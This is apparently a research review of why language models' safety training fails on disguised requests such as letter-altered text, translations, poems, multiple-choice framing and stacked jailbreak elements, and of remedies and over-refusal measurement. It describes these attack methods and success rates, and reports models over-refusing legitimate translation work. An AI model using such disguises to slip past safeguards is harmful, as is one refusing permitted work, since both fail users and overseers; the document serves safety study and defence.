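In all the results so far, a tenth of the altered training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, so the models could have learned to comply from those examples. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 on harmless altered text only. It still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of altered requests, compared with 1.7% of plain ones. The rate on altered requests rose to 61.3% when 5% of the examples were harmful and to 79.7% when 20% were. Harmless altered text was therefore enough to cause the problem, and harmful examples made it worse. GPT-4.1 mini had no such control, so it is unclear how much of its 74.3% came from the code alone.

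With only harmless examples in the prompt, Gemini's rate on altered requests was 11%, about a quarter of the headline figure. Claude's was 28%, more than double its rate when some of the examples were harmful. Li and colleagues don't explain why harmful examples would make Claude safer. The harmful examples may have made the prompt's purpose more obvious, but these figures seem to come from a single run of 100 requests and may not be reliable.

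Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 learned to refuse altered requests only when its training included refusals in that form. Adding refusals in plain English reduced harmful answers to altered requests only from 40.3% to 38.3%, while adding the same refusals in altered letters cut the rate to 8.3%. This is the strongest evidence in the study for mismatched generalization. It also counts against another possible explanation, that extra training of any kind weakens a model's safety training, as does the low rate of harmful answers to plain requests.

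Exam questions are not much like harmful requests, so the researchers also wrote a harmless version of each harmful request. For example, they changed a request for an article on trafficking endangered species to one on protecting them. Altering the letters reduced how often the four models tested this way carried out the harmless requests by only 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points. The same change raised their failure rates on the harmful originals by 51 to 64 points.

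If mismatched generalization is the right explanation, the failures should disappear when a model can no longer read the text. Li and colleagues added noise to the altered text by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters. The table gives Llama 3's rate of harmful answers, which was 67.7% without noise.

| Noise level | Characters deleted | Characters replaced | Characters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
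| 5% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 54.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 29.7% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 36.0% |

Deletion and replacement fit the prediction, since exam scores and the rate of harmful answers fell sharply together. Insertion doesn't seem to fit, because at the 30% level the model answered at most about 1% of the exam questions correctly but still gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests.

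People who read the answers at this level judged 44% of those to harmful requests and 40% of those to their harmless counterparts at least partly relevant, so the model could still follow many requests. Inserted characters leave the original letters in place and in order, and the gist of a request is easier to recover than every detail of a mathematics problem. Exam scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a model has understood a simple request. For example, a model might misread the numbers in a sum but still recognise a request for a joke about a neighbour.

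Llama 3's safety training remained and could still work once the request was in plain English. When Li and colleagues had the model write out the decoded request before answering, its rate of harmful answers fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and Gemma's fell from 49.3% to 20.7%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when GPT-4o mini decoded requests step by step.

### How far the result extends

The gap between ability and refusal also appears in larger models. Llama 3 70B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 63% of altered ones. But on a test that spread each harmful request over three turns of conversation, Llama 3 8B's rates were 12.7% and 15.3% after harmless training, a gap of only 2.6 percentage points.

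An answer classed as "harmful" may also give little useful help. In one run with harmless training, Llama 3 complied with 41% of altered requests, refused 10% and gave unclear answers to the remaining 49%. The model had clearly stopped refusing reliably, but the two compliant answers printed in the paper are vague and repetitive.

Other trained behaviours weakened along with refusal. On questions about ambiguous situations, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, Gemini chose the stereotyped answer 2.0% of the time in plain text and 15.7% in altered text. It also agreed with opinions the user had stated more often, 52.0% of the time in plain text and 68.7% in altered text. Li and colleagues see this as a general failure of trained values to carry over to altered text. A simpler possibility is that a model misses some of the details in unfamiliar text and guesses.

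Commercial safeguards can hide the effect. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of altered requests, and in 70% of cases it stopped using the code and refused in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty answers throughout the test. Li and colleagues attribute this to new filtering by Anthropic and can't tell whether the models themselves would have refused.

### Looking for harm inside the model

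A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. If a model detects that a request is harmful, its activations should contain some trace of this. Li and colleagues used two methods to look for that trace in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations from one layer. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and gives a score:

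score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h* values are the activations, and the researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Li and colleagues trained their probes on plain requests. In layers 16 to 20, around the middle of the model, the probes reached an AUC of about 99% on other plain requests. On altered requests, their AUC was about 50% in the first eight layers and only about 80% in layers 16 to 20. The model therefore represents some of the harmfulness of an altered request, but in later layers and less clearly than for a plain one.

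The 80% could also reflect a limit of the probe. Because it was trained on plain text, it detects harmfulness only in the pattern of numbers that plain text produces inside the model. The model might represent the harmfulness of altered text just as clearly but in a different pattern, which the probe would partly miss. A probe trained on altered requests could distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report one. In either case, the signal is weaker in the pattern that the model's refusals probably depend on.

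A probe can show that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it, which activation patching tests. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves some of its activations, and copies them into a run on a different input. If the answer changes, those activations affect it. Li and colleagues copied activations from plain harmful requests into runs on altered versions of the same requests. Harmful answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model trained only on harmless text, and from 68% to 8% in the model also trained on harmful examples.

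The patching results are good evidence that the refusal mechanism still works and that altered requests fail to trigger it, but weaker evidence that this happens because the harmfulness signal is missing. The copied activations come from the whole plain request, so they may carry its wording as well as its harmfulness, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with activations from a harmless plain request.

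The researchers also investigated where in the model the decoding happens. The extra training had added a small set of weights to each layer. When the researchers switched off the added weights in the first eight layers, successful decoding fell from 85.3% to 2.3%, while exam scores on plain text held up. With the added weights in only those eight layers, the model decoded 48.7% of the text but answered just 17.3% of altered exam questions correctly. Decoding thus depends on the early layers, but answering the decoded question also depends on changes in later layers.

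### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training may also be fragile because it mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. Suppose *x* is a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer whose first token is *h*₁. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

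P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training can bring this product close to zero by making the first token very unlikely, even if the model would be likely to finish the answer after that token. Such a model looks safe until something makes it begin its answer differently.

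Qi and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama 2's chat version opened 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. On harmful answers, the chat models' token probabilities differed most from those of their base models over the first few tokens. Base models even became fairly safe when the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for them to continue. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own but only 2.1% after an apologetic opening.

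Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite, supplying the start of a harmful answer. Llama 2's chat version went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after 40. Further training on examples in which an answer starts harmfully but breaks off into a refusal reduced these rates to 2.8% and 4.5%, so the model's weakness did depend on how its safety training worked. Both model families are now old, and the safety training of current assistants may be less shallow.

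Shallow safety training would make competing objectives more dangerous, because many tasks determine how the answer begins. A translation starts with the translated first words of the source, and a coded reply starts with odd letters, so neither leaves much room for a stock refusal. Qi and colleagues didn't test such tasks, but multiple-choice questions are a similar case, since the whole answer can be a single letter.

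Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The models refused many of the questions when they were open-ended, but almost none when they offered a choice of four answers. The researchers estimated from each layer which token the model was likely to output. With open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal in Llama 3.1 8B rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple choice, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal stayed near zero.

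They also calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activations for requests the model answered from the average for requests it refused. The closer a new request's activations point in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for an unrelated one. In Llama 3.1, the questions the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 when open-ended and about 0.035 as multiple choice. Harmless questions scored 0.03.

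The instruction to reply with a letter was what suppressed refusals, and it worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message. This comes close to demonstrating competing objectives directly. However, disabling ten components that promote the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal only from just under 1% to about 5%, and the effect was even weaker in the other model, Qwen3 8B. Competition with those components therefore explains only part of the missing refusals.

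Two results show that the opening of an answer doesn't always determine whether a model refuses. Llama 2, one of the models whose safety training Qi and colleagues found to be shallow, refused to translate more than 90% of Fu and colleagues' harmful documents, even though a translation request calls for an opening that isn't a refusal. When the models Li and colleagues tested wrote out a decoded request before answering it, they often refused many tokens into the reply.

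### Combining disguises

If safety training covers each disguise separately, it might still miss combinations. Wei and colleagues found that combinations were among their strongest attacks. One that joined Base64 to several instructions about the answer succeeded on 94% of their 32 requests with GPT-4, compared with 34% for Base64 alone. In April 2026, Shida, Imai and Kansa, researchers at a security company, tested the idea on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety before it answers. Their attack in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role for the model and a demand that it rate its own confidence.

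| Elements used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Table | 14.3% |
| Table and expert role | 28.6% |
| Expert role and confidence rating | 42.9% |
| Table and confidence rating | 71.4% |
| All three | 71.4% |

Shida and colleagues attribute the increase to overload: the extra tasks take up reasoning that the model would otherwise use for safety. But adding the expert role to the table and confidence rating made no difference, when overload should have caused a further increase. They also cite the results as support for mismatched generalization, although a request for "bad" examples in a teaching table looks at least as much like competing objectives.

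The success rates are also less reliable than they look, because they may count categories rather than prompts. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories, but every rate is an exact number of sevenths, and the paper's table lists them as successful categories, such as five out of seven. If the researchers counted whole categories, the rise from 14.3% to 71.4% means four more categories succeeded. They also don't report results for the expert role or the confidence rating alone, so the experiment can't show that each element is weak on its own.

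### Summaries and poems

Neither explanation yet accounts for the differences between text-processing tasks, even combined with the gap in training data that Fu and colleagues suspect. Nobody seems to have measured refusal inside a model as it summarizes or translates, as Epifantsev and colleagues did for multiple choice. One untested idea is that a summary can open with a neutral phrase like "The writer complains", while a translation has to begin with the hostile words. That might explain why Llama 2 refused to summarize less often than it refused to translate, but not why Chu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, which may come from their different way of counting.

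The effect of poetry is harder to explain. Under competing objectives, rhyme in the request should have little effect, yet rewriting requests as verse raised compliance about fivefold in the largest test. Wei and colleagues' "poems" attack doesn't help explain this, because it asked for harmless poems alongside a prose answer to the harmful request. Bisconti and colleagues favour an explanation similar to mismatched generalization, suggesting that safeguards depend on features of ordinary prose. If so, models that understand verse better should fail more often, but the evidence for that is mixed, even within OpenAI's models.

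The grammar of a request may affect whether a model refuses it. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements, the highest rates of any grammatical form tested. It also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, at 25% and 30%, so grammar seems to affect refusal independently of harm. Although a poem may turn a command into a description, the hand-written poems in the best-known study all ended with an explicit instruction, so the change in grammar can't be the main reason they worked.

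Vocabulary is a stronger candidate explanation. In tests by Sorokoletova and colleagues, restoring explicit harmful words to poems made Qwen3-14B's answers safer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) appears to contradict this, because a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still refused 100% of harmful requests after alarming words were removed. It also refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

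These findings can both be true if alarming words are enough to cause a refusal but aren't necessary for one. A plainly worded harmful request is still recognizable without them. In a poem, metaphor may also hide the purpose, leaving the explicit words as the only clear sign of harm. That would explain why restoring them helped, but this is a guess, because the two studies used different models and rewrote requests in different ways.

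Sorokoletova and colleagues' measurements of attention don't settle the question. The team reduced the attention over the first 50 tokens of each answer to 72 averages, and this averaging could easily lose a signal about harm. Attention also doesn't show what the model has inferred from the tokens it attends to.

The methods Li and colleagues used on altered letters would be more informative. A probe trained on prose could show whether the model detects harm less clearly in verse, and patching in activations from the prose version of a request could show whether they restore refusal. Training one copy of a model on refusals of poems and another on refusals of prose would test mismatched generalization more directly. No one seems to have published any of these experiments on poetry.

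## What users ask for, and what developers' rules allow

Most of the experiments so far used requests that researchers wrote or selected because they expected trouble, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive toxic output. An audit of everyday requests and several logs of real conversations suggest that such output is rare, at least if we count only what an automatic scorer recognizes. But a scorer can't distinguish someone who wants to abuse a neighbour from someone who needs help reading abuse. Developers face the same difficulty when they write rules about text that users supply.

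### Thirteen toxic replies in 52,002

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used the Perspective API to score Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of 52,002 prompts with GPT-4's replies. The average score was 0.027. Only 13 replies, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5.

Two kinds of request led to those 13 replies. Some asked for hostile writing, such as an alliterative insult or an aggressive conversation between two people. Others were questions about language, such as what another word for "stupid" is. A good answer to such a question may contain rude words without insulting anyone.

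The table shows the scores by type of task.

| Task | Requests | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 18,213 | 0.036 | 0.762 |
| English language and text editing | 2,779 | 0.031 | 0.479 |
| Translation | 727 | 0.024 | 0.589 |
| Information | 15,485 | 0.023 | 0.378 |
| Recommendations | 2,494 | 0.022 | 0.568 |
| Practical problems | 7,561 | 0.021 | 0.378 |
| Programming | 4,743 | 0.018 | 0.427 |

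Creative writing requests produced replies with an average toxicity score up to twice that of other tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being up to twice as likely to produce toxic replies, but both averages are far below the usual cut-off for toxicity. They also suggest that questions about offensive words help explain the fairly high average for language tasks. But no reply in that category scored above 0.479, so all 13 toxic replies must belong to creative writing, translation or recommendations. GPT-3.5 sorted the requests into categories, with errors in about 11% of a checked sample, and may have filed "suggest a word" under recommendations.

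Translation and text editing together make up less than 7% of the collection, so it contains few of the text-processing tasks that matter most here. Its builders assembled it to train other models, and it isn't a log of real use. People with hostile aims probably make different requests from the ones it contains.

Zhang and colleagues also made 20 direct requests for insults in various literary forms, without naming a target. GPT-4 answered all of them, with an average toxicity score of 0.478 and a maximum of 0.892. It refused when the request named a group, such as a nationality or a gender. So in 2023 a user could get a general-purpose insult without disguising the request, and could have added the target by hand afterwards.

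GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the same requests and averaged 0.334. The researchers attribute the lower score mainly to its refusals. But even if every refusal had scored zero, the remaining replies would have averaged only 0.39 (0.334/0.86), so refusals probably account for less than half of the gap.

The audit also found that insults in German scored 0.602 on average, compared with 0.406 in English, and Zhang and colleagues advised users to be careful in German. When they translated the replies into English, the averages were 0.395 for German and 0.387 for English. Most of the difference may therefore have come from how Perspective scores German, as *Aya Model* also suggests. The translation step could also have softened the German. On a separate set of ten prompts, "translating" English replies into English, in effect paraphrasing them, cut their average from 0.421 to 0.251.

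### Logs of real conversations

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) collects a million conversations between users and chatbots. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at least one message in 5% of them. The researchers expect the true share of harmful conversations to be higher, because the service may miss many cases.

That 5% covers all the service's categories, including sexual and violent content, and the flagged message could be the user's or the chatbot's. Luong and colleagues searched specifically for hateful replies and found them in about 0.7% of the first exchanges in a million conversations.

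*WildChat* (2024) presents a similar log of ChatGPT conversations and reports higher toxicity rates than in other collections. But the moderation service classed 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual, so at most about one in nine was flagged only for something else, such as harassment. Most of the test sets define toxicity by rudeness, and sexual requests need not be rude, so WildChat's users may have been no more toxic by that definition than users in the other collections.

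*WildVis* (2024), a tool for searching the two logs, shows more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Creative writing had the highest average toxicity score in Zhang and colleagues' audit, so some of the difference in toxicity between the logs may come from how people used the chatbots.

Automatic labels are less reliable on messages to chatbots than on the comments that most classifiers were trained on. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real user queries to an open-source chatbot and found that models trained on existing toxicity data sets, most of which come from social media, did poorly on them. One likely reason is that people address a chatbot differently from an opponent in a comment thread. For example, "Please write a limerick about my neighbour's awful singing" is a polite request, even if the resulting limerick is insulting.

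There seems to be no published count of how many toxic requests in these logs came as stories, translations or rewrites. A toxicity filter alone couldn't produce one; someone would also have to read a sample and record the form of each request and who supplied the hostile words. Luong and colleagues' prompts can't be used instead, because they were selected in a way that makes them untypical of ordinary use. It is therefore unclear whether the disguises in the experiments are common among real users or mainly a concern of researchers.

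### What logs leave out

A log records what a user typed and the model's reply, but not what the user did with it. If someone asked for an insult in Spanish, the log doesn't show whether they sent it to a neighbour or were studying the language. Automatic labels will also miss some encoded requests and implicit insults.

Researchers often remove the relevant conversations before starting their analysis. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. It then excluded conversations labelled as adversarial or explicit, and those in which the model refused immediately. The remaining sample suits a study of failures in ordinary work, but it can't be used to estimate how often people ask for abusive text, or how often a model refuses a moderator who needs a translation.

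The logs are also getting old. WildChat's conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users may have learned new ways to ask since then, and current models respond differently from older ones.

### Four users with the same sentence

Four people might bring a chat assistant the same French sentence, which translates as "Keep singing, you tuneless goose, and you'll be sorry."

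| User | Request | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Translate a reported message into English | An accurate translation, with both the insult and the threat intact |
| Journalist | Translate a message sent to a street singer, for an article about threats | The same translation |
| Novelist | Make the line nastier, for a quarrel between two characters | A new and harsher line |
| Harasser | Translate the message into English, which the neighbour reads | The same translation that the journalist received |

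For the moderator and the journalist, a softened translation is a mistake. If "you'll be sorry" becomes "you may come to regret it", the moderator might leave a threat online and the journalist might misreport one. Refusing to translate also fails them, though at least they can see the refusal.

The novelist is asking the model to add hostility that wasn't in the source, which is closer to requesting an original insult than a translation, even though the novelist supplies the starting text. A harasser might ask for the same rewrite.

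Of the four, the journalist and the harasser are hardest to tell apart, since they could send identical messages. A rule based only on the text and the task has to treat them alike. Context sometimes helps, as when a moderation company explains its business in the system prompt, but a harasser can easily claim to be a journalist.

### OpenAI's rule on supplied text

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text the user has provided, even when the result would normally be disallowed. This covers tasks such as translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying and correcting grammar. The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers who build on the model can override it.

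The exception covers only material already in the user's text, so the model must not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts or improve instructions for doing harm. The user has to supply the text itself, not just a link or a title. The exception applies only to content that the Spec treats as "restricted" or "sensitive", and it doesn't override other policies. Users can't use it to obtain new disallowed material even if they have a good reason, such as genuine research.

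On this reading, the model translates for the moderator and the journalist, and also for a harasser who doesn't mention his plans. If he reveals an illicit purpose, a separate rule requires the model to refuse, even if it would have helped in another context. In one of the Spec's examples, the model calculates the volume of a sphere for a user who asks about a spherical bomb, but not for one who says he wants to build it. Under the Spec, models also shouldn't ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. The moderator therefore doesn't have to explain the request, but the rule stops only harassers who volunteer their aims.

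The novelist's request falls outside the exception because it is for new hostile text. It comes under a rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals. That rule doesn't apply when a user explicitly asks for the abuse, as long as no other rule forbids it. In the Spec's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him, and the model would be wrong to refuse. The mockery in that example is aimed at the user himself, so it doesn't settle how a model should treat a request to insult a real neighbour.

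Hateful content has stricter rules. Models must not produce slurs or insults aimed at protected groups, though they may quote hateful material for critical, analytical or educational purposes. The rule on gore and erotica also allows for artistic contexts, but the rule on hate doesn't mention them, so a novelist writing a bigoted character has less explicit protection than one writing a violent scene. It also isn't entirely clear how the rule on hate interacts with the exception for supplied text. Hateful content seems to count as sensitive, since the Spec permits it only in certain contexts, but neither of the exception's two worked examples involves hate. One is a German translation of a question about buying cannabis, and the other extracts names and phone numbers from a directory of former students.

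If the Spec allows a model to write an untargeted insult on request, someone who gets one through a poem hasn't bypassed a safeguard. Disguising a request matters more for hate against groups, which models are supposed to refuse. Chu and colleagues counted GPT-5.2's faithful translations of hateful texts as harmful output, but OpenAI may consider those translations correct.

### Changes to the Model Spec, and Anthropic's approach

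A version of the exception already existed in the February 2025 Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says it covered restricted and sensitive content but not the more serious "prohibited" category. OpenAI revised the Spec again on August 18, 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention new guidance about teenagers and false premises and some small edits, but no change to the treatment of supplied text.

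The revision of October 29, 2026 went further and reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have reversed the rule on supplied text, though the details quoted above come from the 2025 version.

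Even under the same rule, the new values could pull a model in different directions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attention to the people affected. Both would seem to favour the neighbour, while faithfulness to intent favours whoever typed the request. A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what a user wants. This could help a model recognize someone who moderates comments every day, but it would help less with a stranger's first message. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. The same is true of the cannabis and directory examples.

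Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. A model guided by character has to judge each request individually. That might give the novelist a better answer, but it also makes it harder for a moderation company to predict whether the model will translate its next batch of complaints.

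A published rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models don't yet fully reflect it, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. That average covers the whole Spec, so the rate for translating abuse could be much higher or lower.

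### Does a translation add harm?

OpenAI's main argument for the exception is that a user who already has a text gains little dangerous ability when a model transforms it, especially when ordinary translation programs and spell-checkers can do the same job. The exception also benefits content moderators and people who label data, who need this help.

The argument on the other side is that someone can have an insult without being able to use it. Berezin and colleagues' account of toxicity implies that a threat in French may do little to a neighbour who can't read it until someone translates it into English. Chu and colleagues' appeal to translators' professional ethics also supports this side.

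Polishing abuse can also make it more effective. A threat full of grammatical mistakes may look like a prank, and correcting them makes it easier to take seriously. OpenAI partly accepts this, because the exception forbids models to correct or clarify instructions for harmful activities, but it sets no similar limit for threats or insults.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who send a certain request are harassers. Each harasser who gets the text does harm *H*, and each legitimate user who gets it gains a benefit *B*. After a refusal, everyone has the same chance *r* of finding an equally good tool elsewhere. On average, refusing a request prevents harm of *q*(1 − *r*)*H* and costs legitimate users (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*B*. Refusal does more good than harm only if

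*q*(1 − *r*)*H* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*B*

The factor (1 − *r*) is on both sides and cancels out. If one sender in 100 is a harasser, refusal is justified only when the harm from one abusive message is more than 99 times the benefit to one legitimate user, however many other translation programs exist. The availability of other tools isn't by itself a reason to comply, because it reduces the harm that refusal prevents and the benefit the moderator loses by the same factor.

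The argument is stronger if harassers and moderators have different alternatives. A harasser who needs one sentence translated can paste it into any free translator, while a moderator with thousands of complaints may depend on a system built around one model. Refusing to translate then hinders the moderator more than the harasser. Refusing to make a threat sound natural and menacing may hinder the harasser more, because a spell-checker can't do that and few moderators would ask for it. This suggests treating translation differently from rewrites that make a threat more menacing, as the Spec's ban on adding disallowed content partly does.

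The unknown quantity is *q*, and the logs don't supply it.

OpenAI answers that a model often lacks the context to identify misuse, but that the company can respond at the system level by blocking particular requests, watching for unusual activity and acting on reports. This may work against someone who sends dozens of threats to the same person, but it is less suited to a single message. The share of toxic text in an account is also a poor warning sign by itself, because a moderator's account would have more of it than most harassers' accounts.

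### How researchers measure over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, a researcher collects legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, sends them to a model and counts the refusals:

over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests

The result depends on which requests the researcher considers legitimate. Neuwinger and colleagues' objection to OR-Bench, that about a fifth of its prompts are harmful, shows how much this can matter. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts in such a test, the measured rate is

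measured rate = (1 − *h*)*o* + *hs*

where *o* is the true over-refusal rate and *s* is the share of the harmful prompts that the model refuses. With *h* at 0.2, an ideal model would refuse every harmful prompt and no others, and its measured rate would be 20%. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 4.6% on the full benchmark, as reported earlier. If Neuwinger and colleagues are right about the prompts, Llama must have answered at least three-quarters of the harmful ones. Its low score would then partly reflect compliance with requests it should have refused. The first Apertus model's 82.6% is bad on any reading, because at least 78% of the harmless prompts must have been refused.

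An over-refusal rate is more informative when compared with the refusal rate for harmful requests in the same form, as the test with lookalike letters showed. A test that uses supplied text needs a similar comparison. For example, the researcher could have a model translate abusive messages and bland ones of the same length to find out whether it refuses because of the abuse or because it translates that language badly.

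A model can have a high refusal rate on such a benchmark and still rarely refuse users. If it refuses 10% of borderline requests and these make up 1% of its traffic, it unnecessarily refuses only one request in 1,000. The average user would hardly notice, but a moderator, who works almost entirely with borderline text, would have about one request in ten refused.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal, as Im and colleagues did with rewrites that moralized. A translation can fail less visibly by softening an insult, such as turning "tuneless goose" into "poor singer". The model hasn't refused, and a toxicity scorer will probably rate the softer version less toxic than the accurate one. To catch this, a bilingual reader has to compare each translation with its source and record whether the model kept, softened or sharpened the hostility. Without that comparison, a developer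 who trains for fewer refusals and lower toxicity scores could end up with a model that translates every complaint but removes the threats.

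## Trials of remedies and their costs

Most explanations for why disguised requests succeed also suggest a remedy. If safety training misses certain tasks, a developer can add refusals for those tasks. If a model answers without using the information about harm it learned in training, the developer can train it to assess harm before answering. Testing one of these remedies therefore also tests the explanation. Trials of filters outside the model reveal less about the cause, because filters can work whatever the cause is. The trials below measured compliance with harmful requests in general, not toxic language.

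### Refusals for one task, tested on others

Fu was lead author of the experiment in which Llama 2 summarized harmful documents more readily than it translated them. A year later, in *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy by training models to refuse harmful documents in one task and checking whether they also refused them in others. If the refusals carry over, the model has learned something about the documents and not only about the task.

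The researchers collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and paired each with a task and a refusal. They mixed between 10 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 harmless instructions and trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the mix. The main test used 100 other harmful documents.

When models were trained and tested on the same task, 500 examples of refusals worked best overall, and adding more helped little or made things worse. Restoring capital letters was the hardest task to protect. With same-task training, neither model refused more than 28% of harmful documents. Llama 2 still processed 75% of the harmful documents after training on 500 refusals for that task, but only 30% when the 500 refusals came equally from all five tasks. A variety of tasks therefore seems to have helped more than extra examples of the tested task.

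The next table shows how well 500 refusals for one task protected the other four. Each figure is the share of harmful documents that the model still processed, so lower figures are safer.

| Task in the refusal examples | Llama 1, other four tasks | Llama 2, other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 57.5% | 38.0% |
| Label the sentiment | 41.8% | 54.8% |
| Translate | 36.3% | 54.3% |
| Restore capital letters | 49.3% | 59.5% |
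| Predict the next sentence | 34.5% | 62.3% |

Training on summaries carried over best for Llama 2 and worst for Llama 1. Fu and colleagues conclude that summarization is the best choice for both models, but for Llama 1 this is true only with 2,000 examples, when its rate fell to 22.0%. The rows are also not quite comparable, because each leaves out a different task.

With only ten refusals, both models had processed at least 93% of the documents. Llama 2's fall to 38.0% is therefore good evidence that a gap in training data was part of the problem, and that refusals can partly carry over to tasks missing from the training. They carried over much less well to altered letters, where refusals in plain English barely helped Llama 3. Llama 2's 38% is still well above the rates in the 2023 experiment, where the released chat model processed between 8% and 19% of a larger collection on the same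 four tasks.

The remedy made Llama 2 only slightly less useful on harmless documents. After training on 500 summarization refusals, it failed to summarize 7% of a set of harmless answers and 3% of a set of news articles, compared with 5% and 3% after ten refusals. Spreading the 500 refusals over five tasks raised the figures to 13% and 4%. Llama 1 became much less useful. After 500 examples, it refused about 30% of the harmless answers and 80% of the news articles, so some of its apparent gain in safety came from a general tendency to refuse documents. The training adds no computation when the model answers.

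These figures count a refusal to translate a harmful document as the right response. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* classes translation as a benign task, so by its standard the refusals to translate that Llama 2 learned are new failures.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Plain refusal examples teach a model what to write but not why. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained this way can often recognize a disguised request but don't use that ability. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary refusals and found that it resisted plain harmful requests much better than ones that used role-play, persuasion, the past tense or a cipher-themed prompt. But when they drew 128 answers to each request and counted only the safest, attack success fell by 60% on average, and to below 10% for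 the role-play and cipher-themed prompts.

The sampling result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model gives a safe answer with probability *s*, the chance that all 128 answers are unsafe is (1 − *s*)¹²⁸. This is only 7.5% when *s* is 2%, so a model that answers safely just once in 50 attempts would do very well on this test.

Wang and colleagues also found that plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones in the model's internal activations, while disguised requests overlapped with the harmless ones. This is closer to Li and colleagues' finding that the signal of harm was weaker in text with altered letters than in plain text. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues train the model on examples that reason step by step about a request before refusing it.

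*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason about safety rules. The company first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety examples. It then put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and had a model write answers whose reasoning referred to them. OpenAI filtered these answers for quality, removed the rules from the prompts, and trained the model on the resulting examples so that it would learn to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the rules, as scored by a reward model that was given the rules.

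In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help in evading the police by shifting every letter, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, checks it against the rules and refuses. The example shows that the method can handle an encoded request, but the announcement gives no success rates for encoded or foreign-language requests. It does report that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

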